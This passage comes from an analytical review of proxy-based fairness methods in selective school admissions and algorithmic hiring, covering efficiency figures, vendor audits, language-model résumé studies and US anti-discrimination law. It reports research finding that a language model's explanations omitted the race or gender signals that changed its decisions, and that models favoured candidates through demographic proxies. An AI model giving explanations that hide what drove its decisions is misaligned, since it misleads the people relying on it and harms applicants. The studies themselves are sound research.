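Their measure of efficiency asks how much of the fall in scores was necessary. They take the average composite score of the students a school would admit on scores alone. They then compare the fall under a given plan with the smallest fall that any plan could achieve with the same share of Black and Hispanic students:

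$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{smallest possible fall in the average score}}{\text{actual fall in the average score}}$$

If Payton admitted students on scores alone, their average score would be 99.1. The tier plan lowers the average to 98.0 and produces a class that is 37% Black and Hispanic. A racial quota could have produced the same percentage with an average a little above 98.8. The quota would have lowered the average by just under 0.3 points, compared with about 1.1 under the tier plan, so the plan is 24% efficient. At Northside, the plan is 20% efficient. The same calculation on the averages from the seven colleges gives 1.3 divided by 3.8, or 34%, which is surprisingly close given the different kind of institution and formula.

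The low figures don't apply to small changes. Reserving a few places by tier would raise Payton's Black and Hispanic share from about 20% to 25% almost as efficiently as a quota. The plan becomes wasteful when the district uses it to bring that share close to its former level.

The applicants' files include cases where the formula reordered applicants of the same race. Payton rejected a Black applicant with straight As, a perfect entrance exam score and a composite of 98.8, but accepted a Black applicant from a lower-tier tract with a composite of 89.3. Northside rejected a Black applicant with a composite of 96.1 who qualified for a subsidised school lunch, but accepted a Black applicant with 90.3 who did not qualify. Ellison and Pathak picked these pairs as extreme cases, so the pairs do not show the formula's usual effect.

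Some of their other figures are better evidence of the size of the effect. Replacing the old quotas with tiers changes who gets 124 places, about a quarter of those at the two schools. Part of that comes from a change in the target Black and Hispanic share, which falls from 52% to 37% at Payton and rises from 28% to 35% at Northside. A fairer comparison is between the tier plan and a quota with nearly the same share. The lowest score that gets a student into Payton is then 89.0 under the tiers and 95.4 under the quota. The gap between the average scores of white and Asian students and those of Black and Hispanic students is 3.2 points under the tiers and 1.6 under the quota. Ray and Sethi's example of the best colour-blind rule, which rejects some high scorers and accepts lower ones, widened the gap for a similar reason.

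### How far a better formula could go

The tiers are crude, and Ellison and Pathak tested several replacements. Three replace the tiers with a bonus to each applicant's score that varies continuously with the census tract. Two others imitate the Texas rule that guarantees university places to the top students of every high school.

| Rule | Efficiency at Payton | Efficiency at Northside |
|---|---|---|
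| Current tiers | 24% | 20% |
| Bonus from the same six-part index | 31% | 19% |
| Bonus from three of the six variables, reweighted | 34% | 24% |
| Bonus from nine variables chosen by a statistical procedure | 38% | 23% |
| Top students of each of 77 community areas | 34% | 25% |
| Top students of each census tract | 15% | 13% |

The fourth rule comes closest to a trained proxy model. Ellison and Pathak gathered 145 additional census variables and used the LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, to find the combination that best predicts whether a high-scoring applicant is Black or Hispanic. The LASSO kept nine variables and gave the most weight to the value of owner-occupied homes. Two of the others, the shares of foreign-born residents who came from Asia and from Europe, indicate ethnicity more than hardship. The rule still performed only modestly better than a simple reweighting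 at Payton, and no better at Northside.

A high scorer from a poor neighbourhood is already unusual for that neighbourhood, so the tract's average characteristics reveal less about that applicant than about a typical resident. Any test of a proxy therefore needs to measure how well it predicts group membership among applicants near the cutoff, not in the whole population. Many of Northside's strong Black and Hispanic applicants, for example, live in the middle-class areas around the school, where they don't get a neighbourhood bonus.

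A sensible-looking variable can work against the target. Home ownership is lower in the tracts where high-scoring Black and Hispanic applicants live, but the association reverses once the regression accounts for the other five components. Chicago has Black middle-class districts where most families own their homes and affluent districts where most people rent, so giving credit for low ownership may help the wrong applicants.

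Ellison and Pathak also construct an example in which admitting students by income tier hurts the disadvantaged group it is meant to help. Two equally large groups apply to a school with places for 20% of them. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the disadvantaged group and from 0.1 to 1.1 in the other. Scores equal income, plus 0.1 for members of the advantaged group. If the school admits on scores alone, the cutoff is 0.9 and the disadvantaged group gets a quarter of the places. Under the alternative policy, the school divides applicants into four income tiers and takes the top fifth of each. In the lowest tier, incomes stop at 0.3, so disadvantaged applicants score at most 0.3, while the others score up to 0.4. The top fifth all come from the advantaged group. The same happens in every tier, so the disadvantaged group gets no places.

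Some members of the group had got ahead because of their high incomes, and comparing people with similar incomes removed that advantage. The example is deliberately artificial, since only income varies within a group, but it shows that a proxy can correlate strongly with a group without helping it.

### Low income as a goal in its own right

It may be unfair to judge a socioeconomic preference by how closely its results match those of a racial one. A district may want to admit more poor students as a goal in itself, and then the poor students admitted under the tier plan should count in its favor.

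Ellison and Pathak checked this by counting students who qualify for subsidised lunches, and concluded that the tier plan is worse than a racial quota even at enrolling low-income students. That is true if the two plans have the same average score. At Payton, a racial quota could have matched the tier plan's 25% of low-income students with an average score of 98.5 instead of 98.0. But if the two plans have about the same Black and Hispanic share, the tier plan enrols more low-income students, with 25% against 19% at Payton and 34% against 27% at Northside. The right comparison depends on what the district would give up.

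A stronger objection to the tiers is that a direct preference for low-income applicants would achieve the same goal better. The Payton figures cover several schemes that add bonus points to the composite score.

| Policy at Payton | Average score | Black and Hispanic | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 99.1 | 21% | 15% |
| 20% of places reserved by race | 98.9 | 35% | 19% |
| Current tiers | 98.0 | 37% | 25% |
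| 7.4 points for low income | 98.0 | 37% | 43% |
| 6.9 points for being Black or Hispanic | 98.0 | 52% | 28% |
| 5.3 points for low income and 2.8 for being Black or Hispanic | 98.0 | 48% | 40% |

The fourth policy does not consider race. It matches the tier plan on scores and racial diversity and enrols far more low-income students, because it uses information about the applicant's own family rather than the neighbourhood. Ellison and Pathak discuss it only briefly, as one end of a range of possible policies, but it seems the study's most useful result for a district that is not allowed to consider race. The policy would depend on families reporting their income accurately, which Ellison and Pathak note may be hard for public schools to rely on.

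No version of an income preference produces as much racial diversity as a racial preference, though. At the same average score, awarding points for race alone yields a Black and Hispanic share of 52%, compared with 37% for income alone. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about American law schools. Racial differences in applicants' qualifications persist among people of the same socioeconomic status, and most minority students at the top schools come from comparatively affluent families. A preference for poor applicants would therefore pass over many of the minority students those schools now enroll.

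### What the scores leave out

All these losses are in predicted grades or test scores, and a critic could reply that neither is the same as merit. The regressions for the seven colleges leave more than 60% of the variation in class rank unexplained. In Chicago, the differences near the top are tiny. When a quota raises the Black and Hispanic share from 20% to 30%, a typical student who loses a place has straight As and test scores around the 96th or 97th percentile. The student who takes it might have scores at the 95th percentile, or scores at the 99th and a single B in seventh grade. It would be hard to argue that this exchange makes a school worse.

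The objection weakens the comparison between policies less than it weakens the claim about affirmative action's supposed overall loss of performance. Both kinds of policy give up some predicted performance, and the colour-blind one gives up more for the same diversity. That conclusion would reverse only if scores understated the ability of students favoured by the proxies by more than they understated the ability of students favoured by a racial preference. This is possible. If a score of 90 from a poor tract reflects as much ability as a 97 from a rich one, the tier plan corrects the ranking, just as a bonus for human-computer interaction might correct managers' neglect of that field. Later grades for students admitted through the tiers would help test this, but Ellison and Pathak report only scores from before admission.

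Their model also builds in a view of what a selective school is for. It assumes that students learn most when the teaching matches their level, so a wider spread of scores is a disadvantage in itself. Someone who thinks a selective school should find neglected talent would draw the efficiency frontier differently.

### Experience after state bans

Simulations hold the institution's goal fixed, but a university may accept less diversity if it becomes harder to achieve. Several American states banned racial preferences long before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, and *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) reviews research on the effects. Many studies find that the bans reduced the percentage of minority students at elite universities, but there is little evidence that they reduced minority enrolment in higher education overall. Universities responded by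 giving weight to non-racial information that predicts race. This offset only part of the fall in minority admissions and identified the strongest minority students poorly.

That last finding matches the pattern in the simulations, but it comes from institutions that actually switched to proxies. Percentage plans were not a full substitute either. One study of the Texas rule found no effect on the quality of the colleges that minority students attended. However, these studies concern state bans, and a national ruling could have different effects because applicants can no longer choose a comparable university in a state without a ban.

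### Applicants who respond to the formula

The simulations so far hold applicants' behaviour fixed. If a formula rewards an address or penalises a maths score, some people will change their behaviour, so the losses measured on old records may be too small.

Fryer and colleagues work this out in a model. Applicants choose whether to make an effort before applying, and effort improves their qualifications on average. It costs members of the disadvantaged group more, so fewer of them make it. Let $A_1$ be the chance of admission for someone who makes the effort and $A_0$ the chance for someone who doesn't. Under a colour-blind policy these chances are the same for both groups. If a share $\pi$ of a group makes the effort, its admission rate is

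$$r=\pi A_1+(1-\pi)A_0$$

Subtracting the disadvantaged group's equation (subscript 2) from the advantaged group's (subscript 1) gives

$$A_1-A_0=\frac{r_1-r_2}{\pi_1-\pi_2}$$

The left side is the reward for effort. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other make the effort. If the college admits 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, effort raises an applicant's chance of admission by 0.10/0.20, or 50 percentage points. If the college narrows the rates to 26% and 22%, the reward drops to 20 points. At equal rates the reward is zero, so applicants have no reason to try. Fryer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share who make the effort approaches zero as the target approaches parity. Separate cutoffs avoid this because each group still competes for its own places. They can raise or lower effort, depending on how demanding the cutoffs were initially.

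The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. The model's college sees only qualifications, so it can admit more of the disadvantaged group only by rewarding qualifications less. A real college can give points for a ZIP code or for parents' education, which applicants can't easily change, and keep much of the reward for studying. The weights estimated for the seven colleges are a more realistic cause for concern. At the four where maths scores count negatively, an applicant would do best to answer some questions wrongly. No college is likely to adopt such a weight openly, and Ellison and Pathak dropped variables from their index when the sign would have penalised families for living in poorer areas.

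The Chicago simulations hold students' school preferences fixed while changing the admissions rules. This is reasonable because the assignment procedure gives students no reason to misstate their preferences. But the simulations don't account for the possibility that families could move or claim an address in a lower tier.

There is little evidence on effort itself. Fryer and colleagues had no data to estimate the long-run effect, and doubted that comparing states would reveal it, because states do not choose their policies at random. According to *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, Antonovics and Backes found little sign that a ban on affirmative action widened the pre-college achievement gap between minority and majority students. A finding about the gap alone cannot test the model's main prediction that a strong colour-blind policy lowers effort in both groups and narrows the gap between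 them. A test would have to track the level of achievement in each group before and after a university began to reward proxies.

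## Evidence from hiring tools in use

Ellison and Pathak could rerun Chicago's admissions because they had the applicants' files and knew the formula. Researchers rarely get that kind of access to commercial hiring software, so they mostly rely on vendors' statements, a few audits and experiments on substitute models.

This evidence mixes two problems that can occur separately. Some tools discriminate through proxies because they learned from past decisions to mark people down for traits common in their group. A hidden proxy effect arises when someone tries to close the gap between groups and the correction works through such traits.

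### Discrimination through a proxy

Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024) recount in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* that Amazon abandoned its résumé screener in 2017 because it gave women's résumés lower scores. Gender was not an input, but the model could infer it from the colleges that applicants listed. They attribute the bias to the small number of women in the training data. They mention no parity constraint, so the case doesn't show what happens when a designer imposes one.

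If Amazon had trained the screener to select men and women at equal rates, the penalty for attending a women's college might have become a bonus. Women from mixed colleges would not have benefited from that bonus, and some might have lost places to women's college graduates with weaker records. An auditor looking for penalties on women's colleges would have missed this problem.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) measured discrimination through proxies in eight language models, four of which also process images. They built about 60,800 résumés that reflect population statistics in five occupations. They split the effect of a protected attribute on résumé scores into the part that runs through job-relevant qualifications and the part that runs through demographic proxies. This revealed patterns that the overall gaps had hidden. For example, a group that gained three points through qualifications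 and lost three through proxies would have no overall gap. Running the same analysis before and after a fairness intervention would help show whether the intervention had removed the proxy effect or only offset it.

### How vendors pass the four-fifths test

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the websites, white papers and webinars of 18 companies that sell algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Fifteen mentioned bias at least in general terms, seven discussed compliance or adverse impact, and three named the four-fifths rule. Several said they build a model, test it for adverse impact, change the model or the data if it fails, and test again. HireVue and pymetrics removed features that correlated strongly with a protected attribute, or gave them less weight. Both companies said that this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little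 loss of accuracy.

The full test involves more than the 80% ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow US guidance by also requiring the difference in selection rates to be statistically significant. If $s_b$ is the selection rate of the group in question, $s_a$ the rate of the most selected group, $n_b$ and $n_a$ their sizes and $\hat p$ the selection rate of the two groups together, they calculate

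$$z=\frac{s_b-s_a}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)}}$$

and look for a value at least 1.96 away from zero. The top row below uses an example from Mujtaba and Mahapatra, and the middle row is the pool of twenty.

| Applicants | Selection rates | Ratio | z | Adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 white, 40 Black | 60% and 30% | 50% | −3.1 | Yes |
| 10 men, 10 women | 60% and 20% | 33% | −1.8 | No |
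| 100 men, 100 women | 60% and 20% | 33% | −5.8 | Yes |

The pool of twenty has the same ratio as the pool of two hundred, but it is too small to rule out chance by this standard.

Raghavan and colleagues compare the vendors' routine to a disparate learning process (DLP). Both produce a group-blind model, but a DLP usually imposes a constraint during training, while these vendors discard features until the rates are close enough. They warn that discarding features may lose useful information and make the ranking within each group less accurate. Scoring applicants by their percentile within their own group would preserve that ranking, but would probably be illegal in the United States.

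Discarding a feature can reorder people. Suppose an assessment adds a score for planning to a score for reaction speed, and men are faster on average. One woman scores 30 for planning and 40 for speed, and another scores 38 and 20, so the first leads by 70 to 58. If the vendor drops speed to bring the selection rates together, the second leads by 38 to 30. The new model reaches parity through a proxy by ignoring a trait common among men, whereas the model in the simulated hiring data gave a bonus for long hair, a trait common among women. If speed matters in the job, the first woman has lost her lead for no good reason, but if it doesn't, the old ranking was wrong.

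Raghavan and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not measure it, because they had only the vendors' public statements. Those statements date from 2019 or earlier, and vendors may have changed their methods since.

### What outsiders learned about pymetrics

More is known about pymetrics, which assessed people through online games, because it let outsiders examine its code and, later, its applicants' scores. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company built a model for each client. Usually, 50 to 100 of the client's best employees played twelve games, which produced 64 features in the audited code. The company trained a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players, and searched for the set of features that predicted best with the least bias.

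To measure bias, the company used a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. The pass rate of the lowest-scoring group had to exceed 80% of the highest group's rate at both the 50th and 70th percentile cutoffs. If no model met this standard, the company deployed none.

The auditors confirmed that the code did this and that the models did not take demographic data as inputs. They also tried to trick the system by supplying manipulated data on the client's "best employees". The search either found no acceptable model or found one that passed. Wilson and colleagues count both results as a success for the safeguards, which is fair for a test of compliance. But a model trained on fabricated examples of good employees could pass the four-fifths test and still select unsuitable candidates from every group.

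The audit provides some evidence that the features can reveal group membership. Between 19 and 30 of the 64 features had significantly different distributions for men and women, depending on the statistical test. With thousands of players, even a tiny difference can be significant, so these counts do not measure how accurately the games reveal a player's sex.

Wilson and colleagues do not compare the applicants a deployed model would recommend with those the most predictive model would have recommended without the bias check, so their audit provides no evidence on how the check affects selection. They had the code and data for one complete client project and may have been able to make this comparison, but they were examining compliance. They had also agreed not to challenge the company's choice of fairness test. The company funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and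 company staff co-authored the paper, though the auditors kept control of the results.

In the longer report on the audit, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues redacted the section on model training at the company's request. The report still quotes a company rule that when two models are equally valid, the data scientist picks the less biased one. Equally valid models can rank people differently, as the experiments with random seeds showed. Choosing the less biased model might therefore determine which women the client interviews without lowering measured accuracy.

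Passing the test before deployment did not guarantee equal treatment of real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. But employers hire for particular positions, and of the 772 with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, even after a correction for multiple statistical tests. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

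The gaps might have been wider without the debiasing, but Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no alternative models to compare. They also had no information on how good the applicants were or whom the employers finally hired. The failures probably occurred because real applicants for a particular job differ from the balanced group on which the company tested its models. If so, a vendor could reorder people within groups before deployment and still not achieve the parity it was aiming for.

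An applicant who lost out when the company's models dropped a feature might also lose out with other employers, because the company stored applicants' game results and reused them for other applications within 330 days. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would produce, but the study does not connect this to debiasing.

### Correcting the list after scoring

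An auditor could instead leave the model unchanged and look for individual decisions to correct. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with the protected attributes and their close proxies set to the values of a favoured group. It flags any applicant for whom the decision changes.

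Barach did not test a hiring tool, despite the paper's title. The main test used census income data and a logistic regression trained for the purpose. Its inputs included sex, race and age group, which Barach calls "proxies" although they are the protected attributes themselves. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 8% to 45%, and the ratio for race from 39% to 58%. Both stayed far below 80% because features such as education and working hours also differ between the groups. Kamiran and Calders had found much the same when they deleted the protected attribute from their data.

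The numbers also imply a side effect. The model accepted 12.8% of people, and the audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that should have been acceptances, so the other 7.1% must have been acceptances that the method would reverse. Correcting all of them would leave

$$12.8\%-7.1\%+0.9\%=6.6\%$$

of people accepted, about half as many as before. Much of the improvement in the ratio may therefore come from rejecting people who had benefited, and not from accepting those who had lost out. (Treating everyone as a member of the favoured groups should rarely lower a score, so the baseline in the experiment may differ from the one in the text.)

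Barach recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer rather than correcting them automatically. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score would find 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% if reviewers started with members of disadvantaged groups. Part of that advantage arises because the change in score also determines who counts as wrongly rejected.

Neutralising sex alone would not change how women rank against each other in a logistic regression of this kind, because it raises or lowers every woman's underlying score by the same amount. Their ranking would change if the designer also adjusted the weight on education or hours to close the remaining gap. Barach's method does not take this second step, so the experiment cannot measure a hidden proxy effect.

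Human recruiters can also change a list after an algorithm has produced it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters saw a list of recommended candidates and could use it or go straight to their own search of more than 180,000 CVs. The lists from their own searches were fairer by gender than the algorithm's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people.

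The search system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters were not directly balancing the numbers of men and women. They may have inferred gender from clues in the CVs, or simply searched more widely. Recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard a vacancy seemed to fill, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the result. Jobindex does not know which candidates employers hired. The study is useful evidence about human oversight but does not test a parity constraint.

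### Language models that screen résumés

Language models can often work out a candidate's background from a résumé. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording, but kept the work history, education and skills the same. In a check on 504 versions, four models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates. They did so for only 8% of white candidates, and mostly answered that they could not tell for the rest. These versions included names, so the check does not show how much the affiliations alone revealed.

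Tan and colleagues tested models on anonymised résumés, but instructed them to answer "unsure" only if a résumé contained no demographic markers. This instruction encourages guessing, and the test measures the demographic information a model can infer when asked, which may be more than it uses when scoring a candidate.

The experiment by Keita and colleagues provides better evidence of use. Five models estimated a salary for each candidate twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés. The researchers then varied the name and pronouns separately from the wording on 300 résumés. Words coded as male, such as "decisive", raised the estimate in all eight cases tested, while a male name and pronouns raised it in four. A woman whose résumé calls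 her decisive would therefore escape part of the penalty, but she would also miss out on the correction if a designer closed the gap by rewarding words such as "empathetic".

The simplest way to debias a language model is to tell it not to discriminate, and Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions. With a basic prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 points in all four open models they tested. When they added a real company's name, location and culture, the gap in one model rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed a gap of 6 to 9 points, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the language about diversity from the company's description did not stop the commercial models from favouring Black candidates.

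In Karvonen and Marks's test on college alumni groups, the models favoured members of groups at Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over members of groups at Georgetown and Emory. A Black graduate of Georgetown would gain nothing from that preference and might lose an interview because of it. This looks like a fairness intervention working through a proxy, but every prompt in the main experiments contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results cannot show whether the instruction caused the preference or failed to remove an existing one.

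Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations. Their edit changed the average acceptance rate by no more than 1.8% in settings that had shown little bias. But the average would not change at all if 50 of 1,000 candidates lost an interview and another 50 gained one. Detecting such changes requires comparing the decisions on each résumé before and after the edit, and comparing candidates of the same race with each other.

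Reading the models' explanations would do little to reveal demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

The usual design of these experiments also limits what they can show about rankings within a demographic group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for 6,006 job postings. Such pairs are good for measuring a gap between groups, but they do not compare two women, or two Black applicants, with different records. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) is more suitable because it gives each of 100 candidate profiles eight demographic versions and asks models to choose between versions of two different profiles. By chance, about one pair in eight should come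 from the same demographic group, or about 50 of the 400 pairs per occupation. Researchers could repeat those comparisons before and after any intervention to see whether it changes how models rank people within a group.

### The records that would settle the question

To measure a hidden proxy effect in a real hiring tool, a vendor would need to score the same applicants with two models, the one it deployed and the best one it had before correcting for adverse impact. Both models would select the same number of applicants. The vendor would also need a list of the features each model used and the applicants' protected attributes, which would be used only for the analysis. Retraining the uncorrected model several times would show how many applicants gain or lose a place by chance.

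The two ranked lists would show who gained and who lost, but not whether the change was a mistake. Judging that requires data on job performance, which employers normally have only for the people they hire. An employer could collect the missing data by hiring a random sample of the people selected only by the original model and another of those selected only by the corrected one, then comparing how they perform, women with women and men with men. The employer should measure performance by something other than the ratings used to train the model, since those may contain the original bias. If 60% of the women chosen only by the original model succeeded, and 50% of those chosen only by the corrected one, the employer would need about 200 women in each group for the difference to be statistically significant.

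Much of this seems technically feasible. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics rescored a random sample of past applicants with 495 of its models and returned usable results for 939 people. If it had kept the models it rejected for adverse impact, it could have produced the missing comparison by scoring the same applicants with those too. The company also told its auditors that it tracked candidates' job performance after clients hired them.

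Neither the 2021 audit nor the 2026 study of pymetrics contains such a comparison. The company's own researchers published selection rates, but only for all applications combined, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Jobindex's logs are closer in form, because they record which candidates were recommended, whom recruiters contacted and how those people responded. But the logs show how recruiters changed a list rather than how a fairness constraint would change it, and a candidate's interest in a job is a poor substitute for performance in it.

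## How the law treats parity reached through proxies

If American employers could openly set separate cutoffs for men and women, few would need a disparate learning process (DLP), because separate cutoffs are simpler and usually more accurate. The main argument for a DLP is that a classifier is safer in court if it never takes an applicant's sex as an input. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, found no case law on that exact point, so both sides argue by analogy from older cases about exams, quotas and pensions.

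### The ban on separate cutoffs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1991 Congress added a narrower ban on adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs for them or otherwise altering their results on any of those grounds. The ban was aimed at race-norming, the practice of grading people of different races by different standards.

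A good reason does not rescue the practice. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city whose written exam predicts success as a fire captain only for white candidates, while its field test predicts success only for the others. The city still could not weight the two parts differently by race. The ban therefore blocks the obvious remedy for a test with the flaw in Ho and Xiang's example, where elective courses predict performance for one group and not the other. (Courts have allowed separate standards for men and women in physical tests, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women.)

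Greater accuracy does not legally justify treating groups differently either. Ho and Xiang point to rulings in which the Supreme Court stopped pension plans from charging women more or paying them less, although women live longer on average. So the proof that per-group thresholds are the most accurate way to reach parity does little to help an employer defend them in court.

It is less clear whether a hiring model counts as a "test". Kim suggests that a model might fall outside the 1991 ban if it relies on historical data, such as a résumé, rather than answers to set tasks. By that reasoning, pymetrics' games look more like a test than a résumé screener does. But Kim expects separate cutoffs set for parity to face legal trouble even where the ban doesn't apply, because they resemble quotas.

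In a 2001 case that Bent cites, a federal appeals court came close to describing a DLP when it gave two examples of race-norming: adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, and altering scores so that each racial group has the same average. The covariance constraint also equalises group averages, but it does so by changing weights that apply to everyone, so in the pool of twenty, two men as well as seven women get the 20 points for human-computer interaction. The dispute is roughly about whether that alters anyone's score "on the basis of" sex.

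### Ricci and the timing of a correction

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on correcting a test for its racial effects. New Haven gave written and oral exams to choose fire lieutenants and captains. All ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant posts were white, as were seven of the nine eligible for the seven captain posts. The city refused to certify the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had passed sued and won. The Supreme Court held that the city had acted because of race, whatever its ultimate aim. The city could have justified its decision only with a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

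The Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Building on this passage, Kim argues that future applicants have no claim to a particular model comparable to that of the New Haven candidates, who had studied for months for an exam the city had announced. On this reading, an employer may replace a model in advance because of its racial effects. Kim also cites a case in which a man lost a post to a woman after the employer advertised nationally to attract a diverse pool. The court held that facing more competition was not a harm the law recognises.

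Bent agrees that an employer may scrap a biased algorithm, but thinks that repairing it with a constraint calculated from race is different. New Haven's exam weighted the written part 60% and the oral part 40%. Bent thinks the city could have switched to a 30/70 split if it had discovered beforehand that this was equally valid and narrowed the gap. Like that switch, the specialism rule applies the same weights to everyone. But the city would have been choosing between two equally good measures of a fire officer, whereas the only purpose of the rule's 20 points was to bring the averages together.

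Kim draws a similar line. If supervisors underrate Black employees who are as productive as their colleagues, an employer may drop the ratings, because white applicants have no right to benefit from faulty data. A model designed to produce proportional outcomes for their own sake is probably unlawful. A DLP that automatically removes features or changes the model until the gap closes falls between these cases, and Kim calls its status "quite uncertain". It becomes easier to defend as the designer's reasons for each choice become more substantive. A bonus for human-computer interaction might be defensible if there were evidence that past managers had undervalued it, while a bonus for long hair clearly would not be.

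Bent offers one argument that would help hiring vendors. An employer may try a neutral selection method, check it against the four-fifths rule, reject it if it fails, and try another. A court could see a parity constraint as the same process done faster, but Bent admits that it could just as easily see a quota.

Bent mainly defends the constraint as a form of voluntary affirmative action. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), allow an employer's plan if it addresses a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and does not needlessly harm other workers. A plan that reserves a set number of posts must also be temporary. Bent would extend the first condition to employers whose own testing predicts a gap, and concludes that such constraints should survive both *Ricci* and the 1991 ban. This is an argument about what courts should do, and it predates the Supreme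 Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions. Kim objects that the defence concedes too much, because it treats every correction as discrimination that the employer must justify.

### Whether inferring sex amounts to using it

These arguments mostly treat a DLP as a rule that does not use an applicant's sex. Lohaus and colleagues dispute this for the fair image networks they studied. The networks' decisions closely matched those of a model that explicitly estimates sex from a photograph and adjusts the score based on that estimate.

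Their legal argument has three steps. First, a decision-maker who treats men and women differently does so whether they learned a person's sex from a form or guessed it. Second, courts accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment when people who are "similarly situated" apart from their sex or race receive systematically different treatment. The two-headed model fits that description because it treats people with the same original score differently according to their inferred sex. Third, if the relevant evidence is how a system behaves, a fair network that makes nearly the same decisions as the two-headed model is in the same legal position.

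A proxy can conceal disparate treatment, but this can be hard to prove. Lohaus and colleagues cite *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), a dispute over voting districts, as a case where plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. In fact, the Supreme Court sent that case back because the state's motive was still in dispute, and in 2001 it ruled for the state. The case therefore gives the principle only weak support.

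Others put more weight on when and why the designer uses the attribute. According to Lohaus and colleagues, Joshua Kroll and colleagues think it safest to build nondiscrimination into a system's initial design. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this relies on nobody knowing how the finished model works, and that their method is a way to find out. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, so even using a protected attribute when making a decision can sometimes be acceptable. Kim reports that Hellman also distinguishes collecting racial data from using it, because the later effects of collection are too remote. A DLP goes further than collection because it uses the group labels to help set the weights.

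The argument from inference is strongest for photographs, where sex is plain to see, and harder to apply to the graduate admissions records, which reveal little about an applicant's sex. A model trained on such records gives some men a bonus and withholds it from some women, so it does not neatly treat similar people differently by sex. A DLP least resembles separate cutoffs when it reorders people within each group the most.

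Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge a possible defence, though they think it would work only in narrow circumstances. If a score comes from biased labels, two people with the same score are not necessarily similarly situated. In the admissions experiment with planted rejections, a model trained on the altered records could have given equal scores to a woman and a man whose true chances of admission differed. An employer would need evidence of that kind of bias, which real records seldom provide.

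### Tracing a lost job to the constraint

A rejected applicant also has to show that the constraint caused the rejection. Bent proposes testing this in a lawsuit by obtaining the program and data, switching off the constraint, and seeing whether the applicant would have got the job. Under the specialism rule, this test would identify the men who scored 77, 74 and 71 and the woman who scored 79. In the graduate admissions experiment, it would identify the 43 people whom only the constrained model rejected.

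In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described a test for causation that changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The test is awkward to apply to the woman with 79. Changing her recorded sex would make no difference, because the rule doesn't take it as an input, but removing the constraint would give her the job. Kim thinks the second comparison is the right kind for an algorithm, since the law should examine the designer's choice to take race or sex into account rather than a variable inside the program.

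But Kim doubts that there is a "correct" earlier model to compare with. Designers choose among datasets, features and methods, and removing one person from the training data can change another person's result. Lohaus and colleagues raise a similar objection to Bent's test. Retraining alone changed about 7% of their network's decisions, so one changed decision is weak evidence. They would look for a systematic pattern across many people.

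This is a good objection to a test based on a single run of a neural network. It is weaker when a vendor builds a model, finds adverse impact and then alters the model, because the first version is an actual baseline. It is also weaker for a logistic regression, which has no such randomness.

Kim's argument implies that a race-aware model may be easier to defend if it raises the chances of some white applicants and lowers those of others, since race alone then does not decide the outcome. Within-group reordering could therefore help DLPs in court, even though it is the main accuracy-based complaint against them. But this defence would be shaky because Title VII protects individuals, so one applicant's gain does not make up for another's lost job.

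### Admissions after the 2023 ruling

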